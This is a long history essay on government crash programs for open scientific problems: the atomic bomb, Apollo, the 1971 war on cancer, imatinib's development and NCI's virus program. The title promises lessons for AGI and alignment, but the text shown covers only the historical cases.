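# Crash programs for unsolved science: cancer, fusion, the brain, and what their records predict for AGI and alignment

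## What a crash program is, and when the science counts as open

A crash program, popularly called a "moonshot", is a large, centrally funded effort to reach a named goal by a named date, sooner than ordinary research would. Governments have started such programs to fight cancer, develop fusion power, build new kinds of computers and simulate the human brain. In 2023 OpenAI began one on AI alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend.

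People who call for a crash program usually point to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, or to Apollo, which landed astronauts on the Moon in 1969. Historian Alex Wellerstein's *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (2013) collects calls for a new Manhattan Project on cancer, AIDS, solar power, fusion, cybersecurity and nutritional supplements. President Richard Nixon cited both the splitting of the atom and the Moon landing when he asked for a campaign against cancer in 1971, according to *Mission Possible?*, a retrospective by the New York cancer center Memorial Sloan Kettering.

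Whether the comparison holds depends mostly on what people knew at the start. An engineering target is a goal whose principles people already understand, so the remaining work is design, construction and testing. An open research problem is a goal for which nobody yet knows which principles or methods will work. Open problems lack basic science, which is knowledge of how something works, as opposed to the skill of building with it.

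Apollo was a crash program in the wider sense all along, but the men who ran it used the term more narrowly, for a schedule forced beyond what they thought sensible. In November 1962 President John F. Kennedy asked them whether about $440 million more would bring the landing forward from October to May 1967, and they disagreed. The exchange is in NASA's *Transcript of Presidential Meeting in the Cabinet Room of the White House*, though the voices on the tape are hard to tell apart, according to NASA's *A Historic Meeting at the White House on Human Spaceflight*. James Webb, the head of NASA, doubted that the money would save much time. Robert Seamans, NASA's associate administrator, warned that a crash effort that hits trouble "can take more time to unsort the difficulties" than a better-paced one. Brainerd Holmes, who ran manned flight, thought the money would speed things up.

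### What the bomb's builders knew in 1942

The physics behind the Manhattan Project was already well developed. Martin and Halina count about half a century of earlier atomic and nuclear physics in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, a reply to calls for a similar project in AI. Physicists had found the neutron and worked out the principles of fission, in which a heavy nucleus splits and releases energy and more neutrons. Those neutrons can split further nuclei, causing a chain reaction. The chemist Ashutosh Jogalekar, in Scientific American's *Why we need to stop comparing every Big Science project*, dates the essentials of the theory to about the summer of 1942.

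Almost all the work was still confined to the laboratory, though. President Franklin Roosevelt approved production of a bomb in January 1942, and the Army set up the Manhattan Engineer District on 13 August, according to the Department of Energy's *Timeline of Events*. The online history *The Manhattan Project* reports that a team of chemists made a microscopic sample of pure plutonium, one of the two possible bomb fuels, that same month. Nobody had yet produced a self-sustaining chain reaction.

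The Department of Energy's *Final Approval to Build the Bomb* gives the order of events in December 1942. On 1 December, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, told the DuPont company to start designing and building piles, the reactors that would make plutonium. The next day, an experimental pile in Chicago ran the first self-sustaining chain reaction. Roosevelt approved the full-scale plants on 28 December. The project and its first big industrial order therefore came before anyone had demonstrated a self-sustaining chain reaction, but most of the money came 26 days after.

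Two questions of method remained. The first was how to get the fuel. Natural uranium is nearly all uranium-238, which will not explode. The bomb needed the rare uranium-235, which is hard to separate because the two behave almost identically in chemical reactions. One method, gaseous diffusion, pumps a uranium gas through porous barriers that the lighter molecules cross slightly faster. Another, electromagnetic separation, uses magnets to bend a beam of charged uranium atoms, and the lighter atoms bend more. In late 1942 a review committee under Warren Lewis of MIT wanted priority for diffusion and believed the magnets could never produce enough material to matter. James Conant, one of Roosevelt's chief scientific advisers, disagreed because only the magnets might yield a bomb's worth in 1944. They settled on a mid-sized magnetic plant, and Roosevelt approved both methods, along with plutonium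 and heavy-water plants.

The other gap was implosion. The simple bomb design joins two lumps of uranium, each too small to explode, into one that is large enough. That design does not work with plutonium, so the alternative was to surround a ball of it with explosives and squeeze it evenly from all sides until it became dense enough for a runaway chain reaction. Jogalekar calls this "a completely novel and unknown technique" at the time. Theorists such as John von Neumann worked on the mathematics, and George Kistiakowsky, a Harvard chemist, brought in precision explosives. The team had to machine charges that focused the blast and invent circuits that fired them all at the same instant, neither of which was available in December 1942.

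### Where the money went

The Manhattan Project's accounts total $1.89 billion through the end of 1945 (Wellerstein 2013, *The price of the Manhattan Project*). Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives the same figures, taken from the official history.

| Item | Spending to end of 1945 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee (uranium separation) | $1,188 million | 63% |
| Hanford, Washington (plutonium) | $390 million | 21% |
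| Raw materials | $103 million | 5% |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico (bomb design) | $74 million | 4% |
| Research and development | $70 million | 4% |
| Overhead and heavy water | $64 million | 3% |

Wellerstein puts the two production sites at about 80 percent of the Manhattan Project's spending, and Los Alamos, where the famous physicists worked, at 4 percent. Nearly three-quarters of the total went to plant rather than operations. He concludes that the project was more a feat of industrial production than of scientific research, and he cites Germany as further evidence. German scientists were not too far behind in understanding, but Germany came nowhere near a bomb because it never moved from the laboratory to the factory.

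That reading is partly right, but budget shares measure spending, and the uncertain parts of a project can be cheap. If Los Alamos had failed at implosion, the $390 million spent on Hanford would have produced plutonium that no bomb could use. Spending on plants was also high partly because no one knew which methods would work. More than half of the project's money went to three plants at Oak Ridge that did the same job, separating uranium isotopes, by different processes. The heavy-water plants were a backup in case graphite failed in the reactors, and the project never used their product on a large scale. When managers know the principle and have a short list of candidate methods, they can pay to try them all, which was expensive but worked in this case.

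### Apollo had its physics, cancer research did not

Biologists tend to contrast cancer research with the Moon landing. Craig Thompson, then president of Memorial Sloan Kettering, called putting a man on the Moon "primarily a spectacular engineering effort" because NASA had all the physics it needed when it planned the missions. Cancer researchers, he said, do not understand enough of the basic science to engineer a solution. Benno Schmidt, the banker who chaired the Senate's cancer panel before the 1971 law, recalled of cancer, Alzheimer's and other diseases that "we didn't know what any of those things were."

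Thompson's account of Apollo slightly understates the uncertainties. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, told the November 1962 meeting, "We don't know a damn thing about the surface of the Moon." Webb said there were real unknowns about whether people could live in weightlessness. NASA's upper stages were to burn liquid hydrogen, which engineers had to store and pump at minus 423 degrees Fahrenheit, and Seamans thought the people working on Centaur, the first rocket to use it, had underestimated the difficulty by a factor of three. Hugh Dryden, NASA's deputy administrator, reminded Kennedy that Mercury, the first manned program, had been planned to take 18 to 24 months and took 39.

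Apollo is still a poor comparison for cancer, because NASA's planners could list what they did not know and say how to find out, and a cancer researcher in 1971 could not. An unmanned lander, Surveyor, would test the lunar surface in time to affect the spacecraft's design. One- and two-week flights in Earth orbit would show how weightlessness affected astronauts.

### Three kinds of ignorance

So "open" covers at least three different conditions, and a program can suffer from one without the others.

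Ignorance of principles means that nobody knows what causes a phenomenon or what laws govern it, which was Schmidt's complaint about disease. Money can put more people to work on the question, but a manager has no list of candidate approaches to fund in parallel and no sound basis for setting a target date.

Ignorance of materials and methods means that the principle is settled but nobody knows which materials or methods will work. Isotope separation, implosion and hydrogen engines are examples, and the lunar surface roughly fits too. Programs facing this kind of ignorance normally run late and over budget, and they can fail, but tests can show which candidates are working, and managers can drop the rest.

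Ignorance about the goal itself means that people do not agree on what would count as success. Martin and Halina point out that everyone on the Manhattan Project knew they had succeeded after the test explosion of July 1945. By contrast, American research on energy technology after the 1973 oil embargo was supposed to diversify energy sources, produce technology that would sell, and protect the environment, and those aims sometimes conflicted. Deborah Stine's study for Congress, *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009), put its cost at $118 billion over 35 years in 2008 dollars, compared with $98 billion for Apollo and $22 billion for the bomb. Observers have generally judged the energy program less successful than the other two. Its yearly budgets were mostly smaller, so the unclear goal may not be the whole explanation.

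Within each kind, openness is a matter of degree. Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson proposed a way to gauge it in *Nature* in 2008, which Arizona State University's *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* summarizes. They were writing about social problems, and they expected research to make rapid progress on one only under certain conditions. The technology has to embody most of the chain of cause and effect between problem and solution, and people have to be able to judge the result by fairly uncontroversial criteria. Research also does best when it improves an existing standardized technical core. Vaccines meet these conditions, but methods of teaching children to read do not, and a century of effort has produced no compelling evidence that they have improved. When the conditions aren't met, Sarewitz and Nelson wanted officials to describe the work as long-term exploration with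 a significant chance of failure.

Requiring a crash program to start from an existing technical core is probably too strict. Apollo met this requirement, since its forerunner, Gemini, was in Dryden's words "a scaled-up Mercury". The atomic bomb project barely met it, if at all, because its technical core in the autumn of 1942 was a microscopic sample of plutonium and a pile that had not yet run. Known principles, a clear goal and a great deal of money were enough for the bomb.

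### Five questions for every case

The first is what the program's leaders promised, and by when. Public and internal dates often differ. Kennedy's public deadline for the Moon landing was the end of the decade. NASA's managers worked to late 1967 or early 1968 to maintain pressure, but Dryden told Kennedy they did not want to commit publicly to 1967. For the bomb, the Army's task was to produce a weapon before the end of the war, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Big Science* (2014). Vannevar Bush, Roosevelt's chief science organizer, told the president in December 1942 that bombs were possible in the first half of 1945.

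The second is what was unknown at the start. Hindsight makes this hard to judge, since any project that worked looks like engineering afterwards. Jogalekar reports that Niels Bohr, who was as qualified to judge as anyone, had thought uranium separation impossible without turning the whole United States into a giant factory. A fair test relies on what informed people said before the results came in, including those who turned out to be wrong.

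The third is what the program spent against what its leaders had said it would cost. Both yardsticks, the bomb and Apollo, are awkward here. Stine gives an early estimate for the bomb of $148 million and a final cost of $2.2 billion, about fifteen times as much. Bush's figure in December 1942 was $400 million by Wellerstein's account and $500 million by the Department of Energy's. Wartime secrecy hid the overrun, and by February 1944 congressional leaders had given the War Department what Stine calls essentially a "blank check". No peacetime program can count on that. Webb protected Apollo by telling Congress at the outset that it would cost between $20 billion and $40 billion. NASA usually gives the total as $19.4 billion and elsewhere as $25.4 billion, neither of which exceeds Webb's range.

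The fourth is what the program delivered, judged first against the goal its leaders named and then against the purpose behind that goal. The bomb came two weeks after Bush's window closed, and Apollo 11 landed in July 1969, five months before its deadline. The bomb's record against its purpose is less clear. The program's founders wanted to deter Germany from using a bomb of its own, but Wellerstein notes that Germany never seriously tried to build one, and the Army dropped the bombs on Japan.

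The last is the counterfactual, or what would have happened without the program. The evidence for the bomb is unusually good. Germany had a laboratory program, and Wellerstein says a small American committee spent several unproductive years on uranium before the Army took over. Neither was close to a weapon. For Apollo, Kennedy said in the 1962 meeting that without the race against the Soviet Union he would have spread the spending over five or ten years. The counterfactual is much harder to judge for open research problems, because scientists elsewhere keep working on them with other funding during the program. Even a discovery made with the program's money might have been made without it.

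## The National Cancer Act of 1971

President Nixon signed the National Cancer Act on 23 December 1971. It enlarged the National Cancer Institute (NCI), the main federal funder of cancer research, and gave its director direct access to the White House. Congress had founded NCI in 1937, and it was already part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's group of medical research institutes. People still remember the Act as the start of a "war on cancer", which many people at the time expected to win by 1976, the country's 200th birthday.

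### Mary Lasker's campaign

Mary Lasker, a philanthropist and the widow of a wealthy advertising executive, was the person most responsible for the Act. KFF Health News' *The War on Cancer at 50* traces her interest to a childhood visit to a laundress with breast cancer, and then to 1943, when her cook fell ill and Lasker saw how little treatment had advanced. In 1959 she complained on television that the country spent less on cancer research than on chewing gum. She thought money could speed up almost anything, and in an oral history from Columbia University Libraries (2006) she calls it "frozen energy that unfreezes itself when you pay people to work". James Holland, a leukemia doctor who advised her, told the documentary makers Retro Report that when he once said the field needed more basic science, she "almost exploded" and replied that people needed medicine.

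After the Moon landing in July 1969, Mary Lasker began calling for a cancer moonshot with a target date of 1976. That December, a committee she had founded ran a full-page ad in the Washington Post that began, "Mr. Nixon: You can cure cancer."

Her main ally in Congress was Ralph Yarborough, a Texas Democrat who chaired the Senate's health subcommittee. In April 1970 he got the Senate to set up a panel of consultants. Lasker dominated the choice of its members, according to *Cancer Crusade* (Rettig, 1977), a history of the Act. Benno Schmidt, an investment banker, chaired the panel, and its members included Sidney Farber, a Boston doctor who had pioneered drug treatment for children with leukemia. The panel's report, *National Program for the Conquest of Cancer* (1970), argued that recent discoveries had opened far more promising lines of research than ever before and that spending was grossly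 inadequate. Yarborough put the spending at 89 cents per American per year, against $125 for the war in Indochina. The panel wanted an independent cancer agency, a national plan, and a yearly budget of $800 million to $1 billion by fiscal 1976.

Yarborough had already lost his seat when the panel reported in December, and few newspapers covered the hearing. Seven weeks later Nixon adopted the cause in his State of the Union address, comparing it to the efforts that split the atom and reached the Moon, and asked for an extra $100 million. He had planned to cut the cancer budget, according to Retro Report. But Senator Edward Kennedy was taking over the health subcommittee and looked like a possible opponent in the 1972 election. Robin Scheffler, a historian at MIT, told KFF Health News that Nixon embraced the war on cancer to take the issue away from such rivals. In April the advice columnist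 Ann Landers, a friend of Lasker's, asked her readers to write to Congress, and about a quarter of a million did.

### The argument over the science

The campaigners' best evidence was progress in treating childhood leukemia, a cancer of the blood. Acute leukemia had once killed every child within weeks or months. Newsweek's *The War on Cancer* (1971) reported that by February 1971, nine in ten children went into remission after drug treatment, half were alive after five years, and doctors had pronounced a few cured. Doctors had learned to give several drugs together or in sequence because earlier treatments had often failed when the cancer became resistant to the drug. Four drugs at once had also worked for some patients with advanced Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymph nodes that had almost always been fatal.

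But only a handful of hospitals could do this. Children flew to NCI in Maryland from all over the country for their monthly doses. A chart in the same Newsweek article put national five-year survival from acute leukemia, apparently at all ages, at 2 percent. The gap between these hospitals' results and the national ones was an argument for spending money, and the panel often said that five-year survival for all cancers could rise from one patient in three to one in two if every patient got the best existing care.

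Leukemia doctors had also made their progress without knowing what caused the disease. This supported Lasker's side more than her critics usually allowed, because it showed that trial and error could sometimes get ahead of the biology. But this success did not carry over to most cancers. The drugs of the time mostly killed dividing cells, and in many solid tumors few cells are dividing at any one moment. Newsweek reported that nobody had yet found equally effective drugs for tumors such as breast cancer.

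Some of the optimism also came from new biology. Scheffler (2013), in *Political Viruses*, argues that the Act had more scientific backing than people now assume, because many researchers thought they were about to find a human cancer virus.

The best-known objection came from Sol Spiegelman, a geneticist at Columbia University, who said that an all-out effort at that time would be like trying to reach the Moon "without knowing Newton's laws of gravity". *Scientific opposition to the war on cancer* (Cook, 2010) takes the line from Siddhartha Mukherjee's history of the disease, which took it from James Patterson's 1987 history, *The Dread Disease*. Cook gives no date or occasion for it. Spiegelman worked on cancer himself. In early 1971 he was testing leukemia patients for signs of a virus and telling Newsweek that the results were central to understanding the cancer cell. Cook also quotes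 James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, predicting a "massive expansion of well-intentioned mediocrity", but Watson wrote that in 1973, after the debate over the bill had ended and the program was already running.

Doctors also pointed out that cancer was nearly 200 diseases with different causes. Time's *Cancer Census* reported in 1971 that a basic understanding of cancer's causes was "still elusive". In the terms of the previous section, researchers were ignorant of principles. NCI's leaders came to agree. Arthur Upton, its director from 1977 to 1979, often had to explain why the program was moving more slowly than the Manhattan Project or Apollo. He answered, as Craig Thompson later did, that those projects had essentially been engineering.

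### Inside or outside the NIH

Lasker's allies wanted to take the cancer program out of the NIH. NCI's budget request had to pass four or five levels of officials, any of whom could cut it, so the president might never see what the director had asked for. Jonathan Rhoads, a surgeon who sat on the panel, described the problem in *The Impact of the National Cancer Act* (1991), a collection of statements for the Act's 20th anniversary. A separate agency, like NASA, would remove those levels. In January 1971, Kennedy and Jacob Javits, a New York Republican, introduced a bill to create one.

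The NIH's leaders, the medical colleges and the main federation of biology societies opposed giving cancer its own agency. They saw little sense in separating cancer research from the rest of biology if nobody knew where the crucial discovery would come from. Philip Lee, who had been the government's top health official under President Johnson, told senators that cancer was not an island waiting for a crash program. According to Memorial Sloan Kettering, many scientists also feared that the program would draw attention away from other research. If cancer got its own agency, campaigners for other diseases could ask for one too.

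In May, Nixon offered a compromise that would keep the program in the NIH on paper but give it considerable independence. The Senate passed it in July by 79 votes to 1. Scientists then found a more sympathetic audience in the House, where Paul Rogers of Florida held four weeks of hearings and wrote a bill that kept NCI under the NIH. The House passed its version in November by 350 votes to 5. The final law kept NCI in the NIH but gave it several privileges that no other institute had.

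Rettig concludes that a small group of well-connected private citizens pushed through a law that the NIH and most biomedical scientists opposed. However, the scientists got most of what they wanted on the structure of the program.

### What the law changed

NCI's director now sends a yearly budget request, known as the "bypass" budget, straight to the president without needing approval from the NIH or the health department (National Cancer Institute, *The 1971 National Cancer Act*, 2004). Congress still decides the amount. The president also appoints an 18-member advisory board that can look into anything NCI does, whereas the old council advised only on outside grants.

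The three-member President's Cancer Panel, which reports to the White House, came out of the search for a compromise in the House, which held no hearings on it. Schmidt opposed the panel because he wanted NCI's director to have personal access to the president. He then became its chairman and, by Rettig's account, the most powerful figure in the program. By May 1972 he had helped replace NCI's director, Carl Baker, with Frank Rauscher, a virologist.

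The National Cancer Institute's (NCI's) *Fifty Years of the National Cancer Act* credits the Act with establishing the cancer centers program, which is a little generous, since NCI had funded specialized centers since the early 1960s. The Act authorized 15 "comprehensive" centers, which would combine research with the best available care and teach local hospitals the latest methods. Congress removed the limit in 1974. Two years later, government auditors found that the first 17 were poorly spread across the country, because NCI had chosen institutions that were already strong in science, and that they were not yet doing much to show local doctors new methods.

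The Act also let NCI expand its clinical trials. Rauscher described two of them in a 1975 progress report, reprinted in The Cancer Letter's *A document in perspective*. One enrolled about 1,700 women with breast cancer at 34 institutions. Surgeons had long treated breast cancer with a radical mastectomy, which removes the breast, the chest muscle and the lymph nodes in the armpit. Among women whose lymph nodes seemed clear, the rate of recurrence after two years was about the same whether surgeons had performed a radical mastectomy or removed only the breast. In the other trial, patients took either an anticancer drug or a placebo after surgery. Among women who had not reached menopause, the cancer came back in 1 of 30 on the drug and 11 of 37 on the placebo. Two years is a short follow-up for breast cancer, but results like these gradually made treatment less drastic and more effective.

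The Act also revived NCI's program for getting new methods into ordinary practice, and the program's budget rose from $5 million in fiscal 1973 to $34 million a year later. NCI and the American Cancer Society used part of their money to screen more than 270,000 women for breast cancer. Otis Brawley, a cancer specialist at Johns Hopkins, comments in The Cancer Letter that this was science "implemented too fast". Doctors had not finished testing the value of mammograms, and the radiologists and pathologists did not have enough training. A pathologist later rechecked 506 of the smallest lesions and found that 66 were neither invasive cancer nor its early form. Almost all of those 66 women had already been treated, usually with a radical mastectomy.

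NCI wrote the national plan too. About 250 scientists met in 40 panels over four months and produced seven volumes. Rettig thinks it was the largest planning effort in biomedical research up to then. The plan helped NCI explain itself to Congress, but managers hardly used it from day to day. That is unsurprising, since they could list the topics worth studying but couldn't know which would pay off, or when.

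### What Congress spent

At the signing, Nixon said that Congress was "totally committed" to providing whatever money the conquest of cancer needed. Rettig's figures include both the authorization, which is the most Congress allowed itself to spend in a given year, and the appropriation, which is the amount it actually voted to provide.

| Fiscal year | Authorization | Appropriation |
|---|---|---|
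| 1970 | n/a | $180 million |
| 1971 | n/a | $233 million |
| 1972 | $420 million | $379 million |
| 1973 | $530 million | $492 million |
| 1974 | $640 million | $527 million |
| 1975 | $804 million | $692 million |
| 1976 | $899 million | $762 million |
| 1977 | $1,074 million | $815 million |

NCI received another $154 million for the summer of 1976, when the government moved the start of its fiscal year from July to October. NCI's budget kept rising, to about $872 million in 1978, $937 million in 1979 and $1 billion in 1980.

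Accounts of the Act usually give its cost as $1.6 billion, the sum of the first three authorizations, but Congress appropriated about $1.4 billion over those years. Still, the panel had asked for at least $800 million by fiscal 1976, and NCI got $762 million that year and $815 million the next. Its budget grew 3.5 times in dollars between 1971 and 1977, but prices rose by about half, so it grew about 2.3 times in real terms. The campaigners got nearly all the money they had asked for, so any disappointment must have other causes.

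Much of the money went to basic research, which Lasker had been impatient with. Rhoads recalled that many people had feared NCI would waste the money on hit-or-miss drug trials, but that most of it went to studying how cells grow, divide and become cancerous. Vincent DeVita, NCI's director from 1980 to 1988, said that NCI had about a quarter of the NIH's budget at one point in the 1980s and paid for half of the molecular biology research in the United States. If they are right, the war on cancer was largely a very big basic science program, though both men had helped to run it and had reason to flatter it.

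### Rising deaths and the Bailar dispute

In 1971 Rauscher, then a senior NCI scientist, told Newsweek that a one-third cut in cancer mortality by 1980 and a two-thirds cut by 2000 were both "very real" targets. Instead, the age-adjusted death rate rose from about 199 per 100,000 people in 1975 to about 215 in 1991. By the mid-1970s, television reporters were asking whether the money had been wasted.

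The most serious criticism came in 1986, when John Bailar, a Harvard biostatistician, and Elaine Smith, a University of Iowa epidemiologist, argued in the New England Journal of Medicine that the United States was losing the war on cancer. They called 35 years of effort, most of it on treatment, "a qualified failure" and wanted to shift research toward prevention.

They based this on the age-adjusted death rate for all cancers combined, because they distrusted survival rates. Suppose a cancer will kill a woman at 70 regardless of treatment. If doctors find it when she is 67, she dies within five years of diagnosis. If a scan finds it when she is 64, she counts as a five-year survivor, and the survival rate improves even though she lives no longer. Brawley makes a similar complaint about NCI's 1975 report, which relied heavily on earlier detection and five-year survival.

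Defenders of the program replied that the combined rate was a bad summary. Lung cancer deaths, mostly from smoking, had risen so much that they hid a fall in deaths from the other cancers taken together. Childhood cancers are too rare to affect the combined rate much, though a cured child may gain 70 years of life. New treatments also take time to reach ordinary hospitals. DeVita wrote in 1991 that the gains from NCI's trials had been "slow to be felt at a national level" but were now visible in the death rate. Samuel Broder, his successor, said that mortality had fallen among people under 65, with less progress among older patients.

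Bailar and Smith were right about the data they had and right not to trust survival rates alone. But their verdict came five years before the death rate peaked, and the replies about delay have held up fairly well. Bailar was unpersuaded. In a second paper, "Cancer Undefeated", published in 1997 when the rate had started to fall, he gave most of the credit to prevention and early detection, as The Cancer Letter reported at the time. He also called for moving two-thirds of the funds, a figure he admitted was a "rubber number", according to The Cancer Letter's *Critic Bailar Declares The Defeat Of Cancer Treatment*.

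### Where the decline came from

By 2023 the death rate was 34 percent below its 1991 peak. The American Cancer Society's *ACS Annual Statistics Report* (2026) estimates that this decline has averted 4.8 million deaths that would have occurred had the rate stayed at its peak. Measured from 1975, when the rate was lower, the fall was about 29 percent, still short of the one-third cut that Rauscher had expected by 1980.

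Five-year survival rose from about half of patients in the mid-1970s to 70 percent of those diagnosed between 2015 and 2021. These are relative rates, which compare patients with similar people who do not have cancer. Earlier detection inflates them, but it cannot explain the whole increase. *Cancer statistics, 2026* (2026), by Rebecca Siegel and colleagues at the American Cancer Society, reports that survival with myeloma, a blood cancer for which doctors do not routinely screen, rose from 32 percent in the mid-1990s to 62 percent in 2015–2021. Over the same period, survival with cancers that had already spread to distant parts of the body rose from 17 to 35 percent.

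Siegel and colleagues credit the fall in deaths to less smoking, earlier detection and better treatment, without estimating each one's share. In a 2024 JAMA Oncology paper, a team led by Katrina Goddard of NCI used statistical models to estimate how many deaths from five common cancers each had averted between 1975 and 2020.

| Cancer | Deaths averted | Estimated causes |
|---|---|---|
| Lung | 3.45 million | 98% less smoking, 2% treatment |
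| Breast | 1.03 million | 75% treatment, 25% screening |
| Colon and rectum | 0.94 million | 79% screening, 21% treatment |
| Prostate | 0.36 million | 56% screening, 44% treatment |
| Cervix | 0.16 million | almost all screening |

By these estimates, reduced smoking gets about 57 percent of the credit, screening 23 percent and treatment 20 percent. The prostate estimate is the least certain, because the large screening trials had conflicting results. The study also leaves out leukemia, lymphoma, testicular cancer and melanoma, for which treatment has helped a great deal, so 20 percent is probably too low for cancer as a whole. Even so, Bailar's view that prevention mattered more than treatment looks right.

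The Act deserves little of the credit for people smoking less. The Surgeon General had warned in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, and Brawley told Retro Report that the Act may have had less to do with the decline than that announcement did. It is harder to say how much the Act improved treatment. Rhoads acknowledged that doctors had made much of the progress against Hodgkin's disease and leukemia just before the Act, and that this progress had created much of the enthusiasm for it. Britain had no such law, and its cancer death rate also peaked around 1990, though British doctors could use American discoveries. The Act's clearest contribution is probably the knowledge of cell biology that NCI paid for, which took far longer to become useful than anyone had told the voters.

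### From a chromosome to a pill

Imatinib, which Novartis sells as Gleevec, shows how long that could take. It treats chronic myeloid leukemia, a slow-growing blood cancer that used to kill most patients within several years.

In 1960 Peter Nowell and David Hungerford, working in Philadelphia, noticed that patients' leukemia cells contained an unusually small chromosome. The federal Public Health Service, the NIH's parent agency, supported the work. Nobody knew whether this "Philadelphia chromosome" caused the disease or resulted from it. In 1973 Janet Rowley of the University of Chicago found that chromosomes 9 and 22 had swapped pieces. She worked at an institute that the university ran for the Atomic Energy Commission.

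Over the next decade or so, teams in the United States and Europe, some with NCI money, found that the swap fused two genes into one. The fused gene made an enzyme that stayed switched on and made the cell keep dividing. In 1990 scientists in David Baltimore's laboratory in Massachusetts put the fused gene into mouse bone marrow, and the mice developed a similar leukemia. This was strong evidence that the gene caused the disease, which suggested that blocking the enzyme might stop it.

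Chemists at the Swiss company Ciba-Geigy, which later became part of Novartis, had been making compounds that block enzymes of this type. Brian Druker, an oncologist in Oregon with funding from NCI and a leukemia charity, tested them on patients' cells. In 1996 he and the company's scientists reported that one compound killed cells with the fused gene and mostly spared normal ones. The first patient took the drug in 1998, in a trial that Novartis paid for, and blood counts returned to normal in 53 of the 54 patients on the higher doses. The Food and Drug Administration approved it in May 2001. In the main trial, about 89 percent of patients were alive after five years.

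The whole process took 41 years, and the mouse experiment came 30 years in. Until then, scientists were still working out the underlying principles, and a manager with a 1976 deadline would not have known which laboratory to fund because nobody had yet identified the gene. After the experiment, the problem was close to an engineering one, and a company could assign a team to it. Imatinib is also a favorable case, because one genetic fault drives most of this leukemia in its early stage. Most solid tumors carry many faults, and drugs against any one of them often stop working within a year or two.

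### The Cancer Moonshots of 2016 and 2022

Politicians kept comparing cancer research to Apollo after the disappointment. In January 2016 President Barack Obama put Vice President Joe Biden in charge of a new "moonshot" and asked the country to cure cancer "once and for all". Aberlin's *Shooting for the Moon* prints those words beside Nixon's. Congress authorized $1.8 billion over seven years, which is modest next to an NCI budget of more than $5 billion a year. Biden relaunched the program as president in February 2022 with a more measurable goal, to cut the age-adjusted death rate by at least half within 25 years. The rate would have to fall by about 2.7 percent a year, roughly twice the average of about 1.3 percent between 1991 and 2023, the best three decades on record. Much of the decline in those decades came from people giving up cigarettes, a gain that can't be repeated among those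 who have already quit.

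## The directed search for human cancer viruses

In 1964, officials at NCI started the Special Virus Leukemia Program to find a virus that caused human leukemia and make a vaccine against it. They borrowed management methods from the military's missile programs. Scheffler told the Cancer History Project that the program was a moonshot, but that people couldn't agree its target existed. Officials later widened it to all cancers and renamed it the Special Virus Cancer Program, and then the Virus Cancer Program. Its budget for fiscal 1971 was $36 million, more than a tenth of NCI's total. The program ended in 1978.

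### The case for a cancer virus

The program's founders believed that viruses caused much of human cancer, and that a vaccine could therefore prevent it, as vaccines had just done with polio. Their best evidence came from animals. Around 1910 Peyton Rous of the Rockefeller Institute ground up a chicken's tumor, strained it through filters fine enough to stop bacteria, and used the liquid that came through to give healthy chickens the same tumor. Few cancer researchers followed this up. In the early 1950s Ludwik Gross did something similar with leukemia in mice, and others confirmed his result in 1953. After that, researchers went from no interest in cancer viruses to excitement about them, according to Baker's *An Administrative History of the National Cancer Institute's Viruses and Cancer Programs*. Another mouse virus produced 23 types of tumor in hamsters.

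The evidence in people was much weaker. *A Contagious Cause* (Scheffler, 2019) describes the panic in Niles, Illinois, where eight children from one parish school had died of leukemia and another five had it. Doctors reported similar clusters elsewhere, though a country with thousands of towns will have some by chance. The most promising lead was Burkitt lymphoma, a children's cancer common in parts of Africa where mosquitoes spread disease. In 1964 Michael Epstein and Yvonne Barr, working in London, reported finding virus particles in its tumor cells.

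Many scientists doubted that any of this applied to human cancer in general. Doctors did not see patients catch cancer from one another. Macfarlane Burnet, an Australian immunologist who later won a Nobel Prize, called viral leukemia "a laboratory curiosity" in 1958. Scientists normally prove that a germ causes a disease by infecting a healthy subject, which nobody could ethically do with a suspected cancer virus.

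### Planning backward from the vaccine

Kenneth Endicott, who became NCI's director in 1960, blamed the slow progress on poor organization rather than the difficulty of the science. In late 1961 he told his assistant director, Carl Baker, to reorganize the virus work. Baker had given up laboratory research and had since read widely in management theory. Baker recruited Louis Carrese, an industrial psychologist who had worked as a systems analyst for the Defense Department.

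Their model was the Program Evaluation Review Technique (PERT), which the Navy's Polaris program had devised in the late 1950s to build a submarine-launched missile quickly. A PERT planner draws a project as a network of tasks, showing which must finish before others can start. In the standard version, the planner calculates each task's expected duration as (*a* + 4*m* + *b*)/6, where *a*, *m* and *b* are optimistic, most likely and pessimistic estimates. The longest chain of tasks through the network gives the expected finishing date, so managers know where extra money would save time.

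An engineer can make estimates like these for a rocket motor, having built others. Nobody could say how long it would take to find a human cancer virus. Baker and Carrese accepted that biology was less predictable and harder to put into numbers, and by 1965 they had written their own version, the "convergence technique". It worked roughly like this:

1. Start from the goal, a vaccine, and work backward to list the phases that must come before it.
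2. Within each phase, name the experiments and the result that would allow work to move on.
3. Chart the research, the information and the supplies as separate flows that run at the same time, so that a failed experiment in one place doesn't stop everything else.
4. Mark decision points, where managers either put more money into a line of work or drop it.
5. Order anything slow to produce, such as test animals or secure laboratories, before the experiments that will need it.

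NCI's officials then hired people to do the tasks. The NIH normally gives grants to scientists who propose their own questions, and other scientists judge the proposals. The virus program used contracts, which let its managers choose the question and pay a university or company to work on it. Endicott got a special $10 million appropriation from Congress. He then asked his planners for a plan to go with it, Baker recalled in an interview excerpted in The Cancer Letter, and they wrote it in three weeks.

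Contracts let the program move fast, and it spent $9.9 million on 48 projects in eight months. Melpar, a defense contractor, got $244,380 to make about three and a half liters of purified mouse leukemia virus, and a Florida company got $720,335 to breed germ-free mice, hamsters and quail. The program could also pay for useful work that few academics wanted to do, such as a blood survey in East Africa to test whether the Epstein-Barr virus caused Burkitt lymphoma.

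### The step nobody could schedule

The program's largest contract in its first year, for $989,000, went to Dow Chemical to design a laboratory that could safely handle human leukemia viruses, although nobody had found one. The NIH went ahead with the building, which cost nearly $10 million and opened in 1970.

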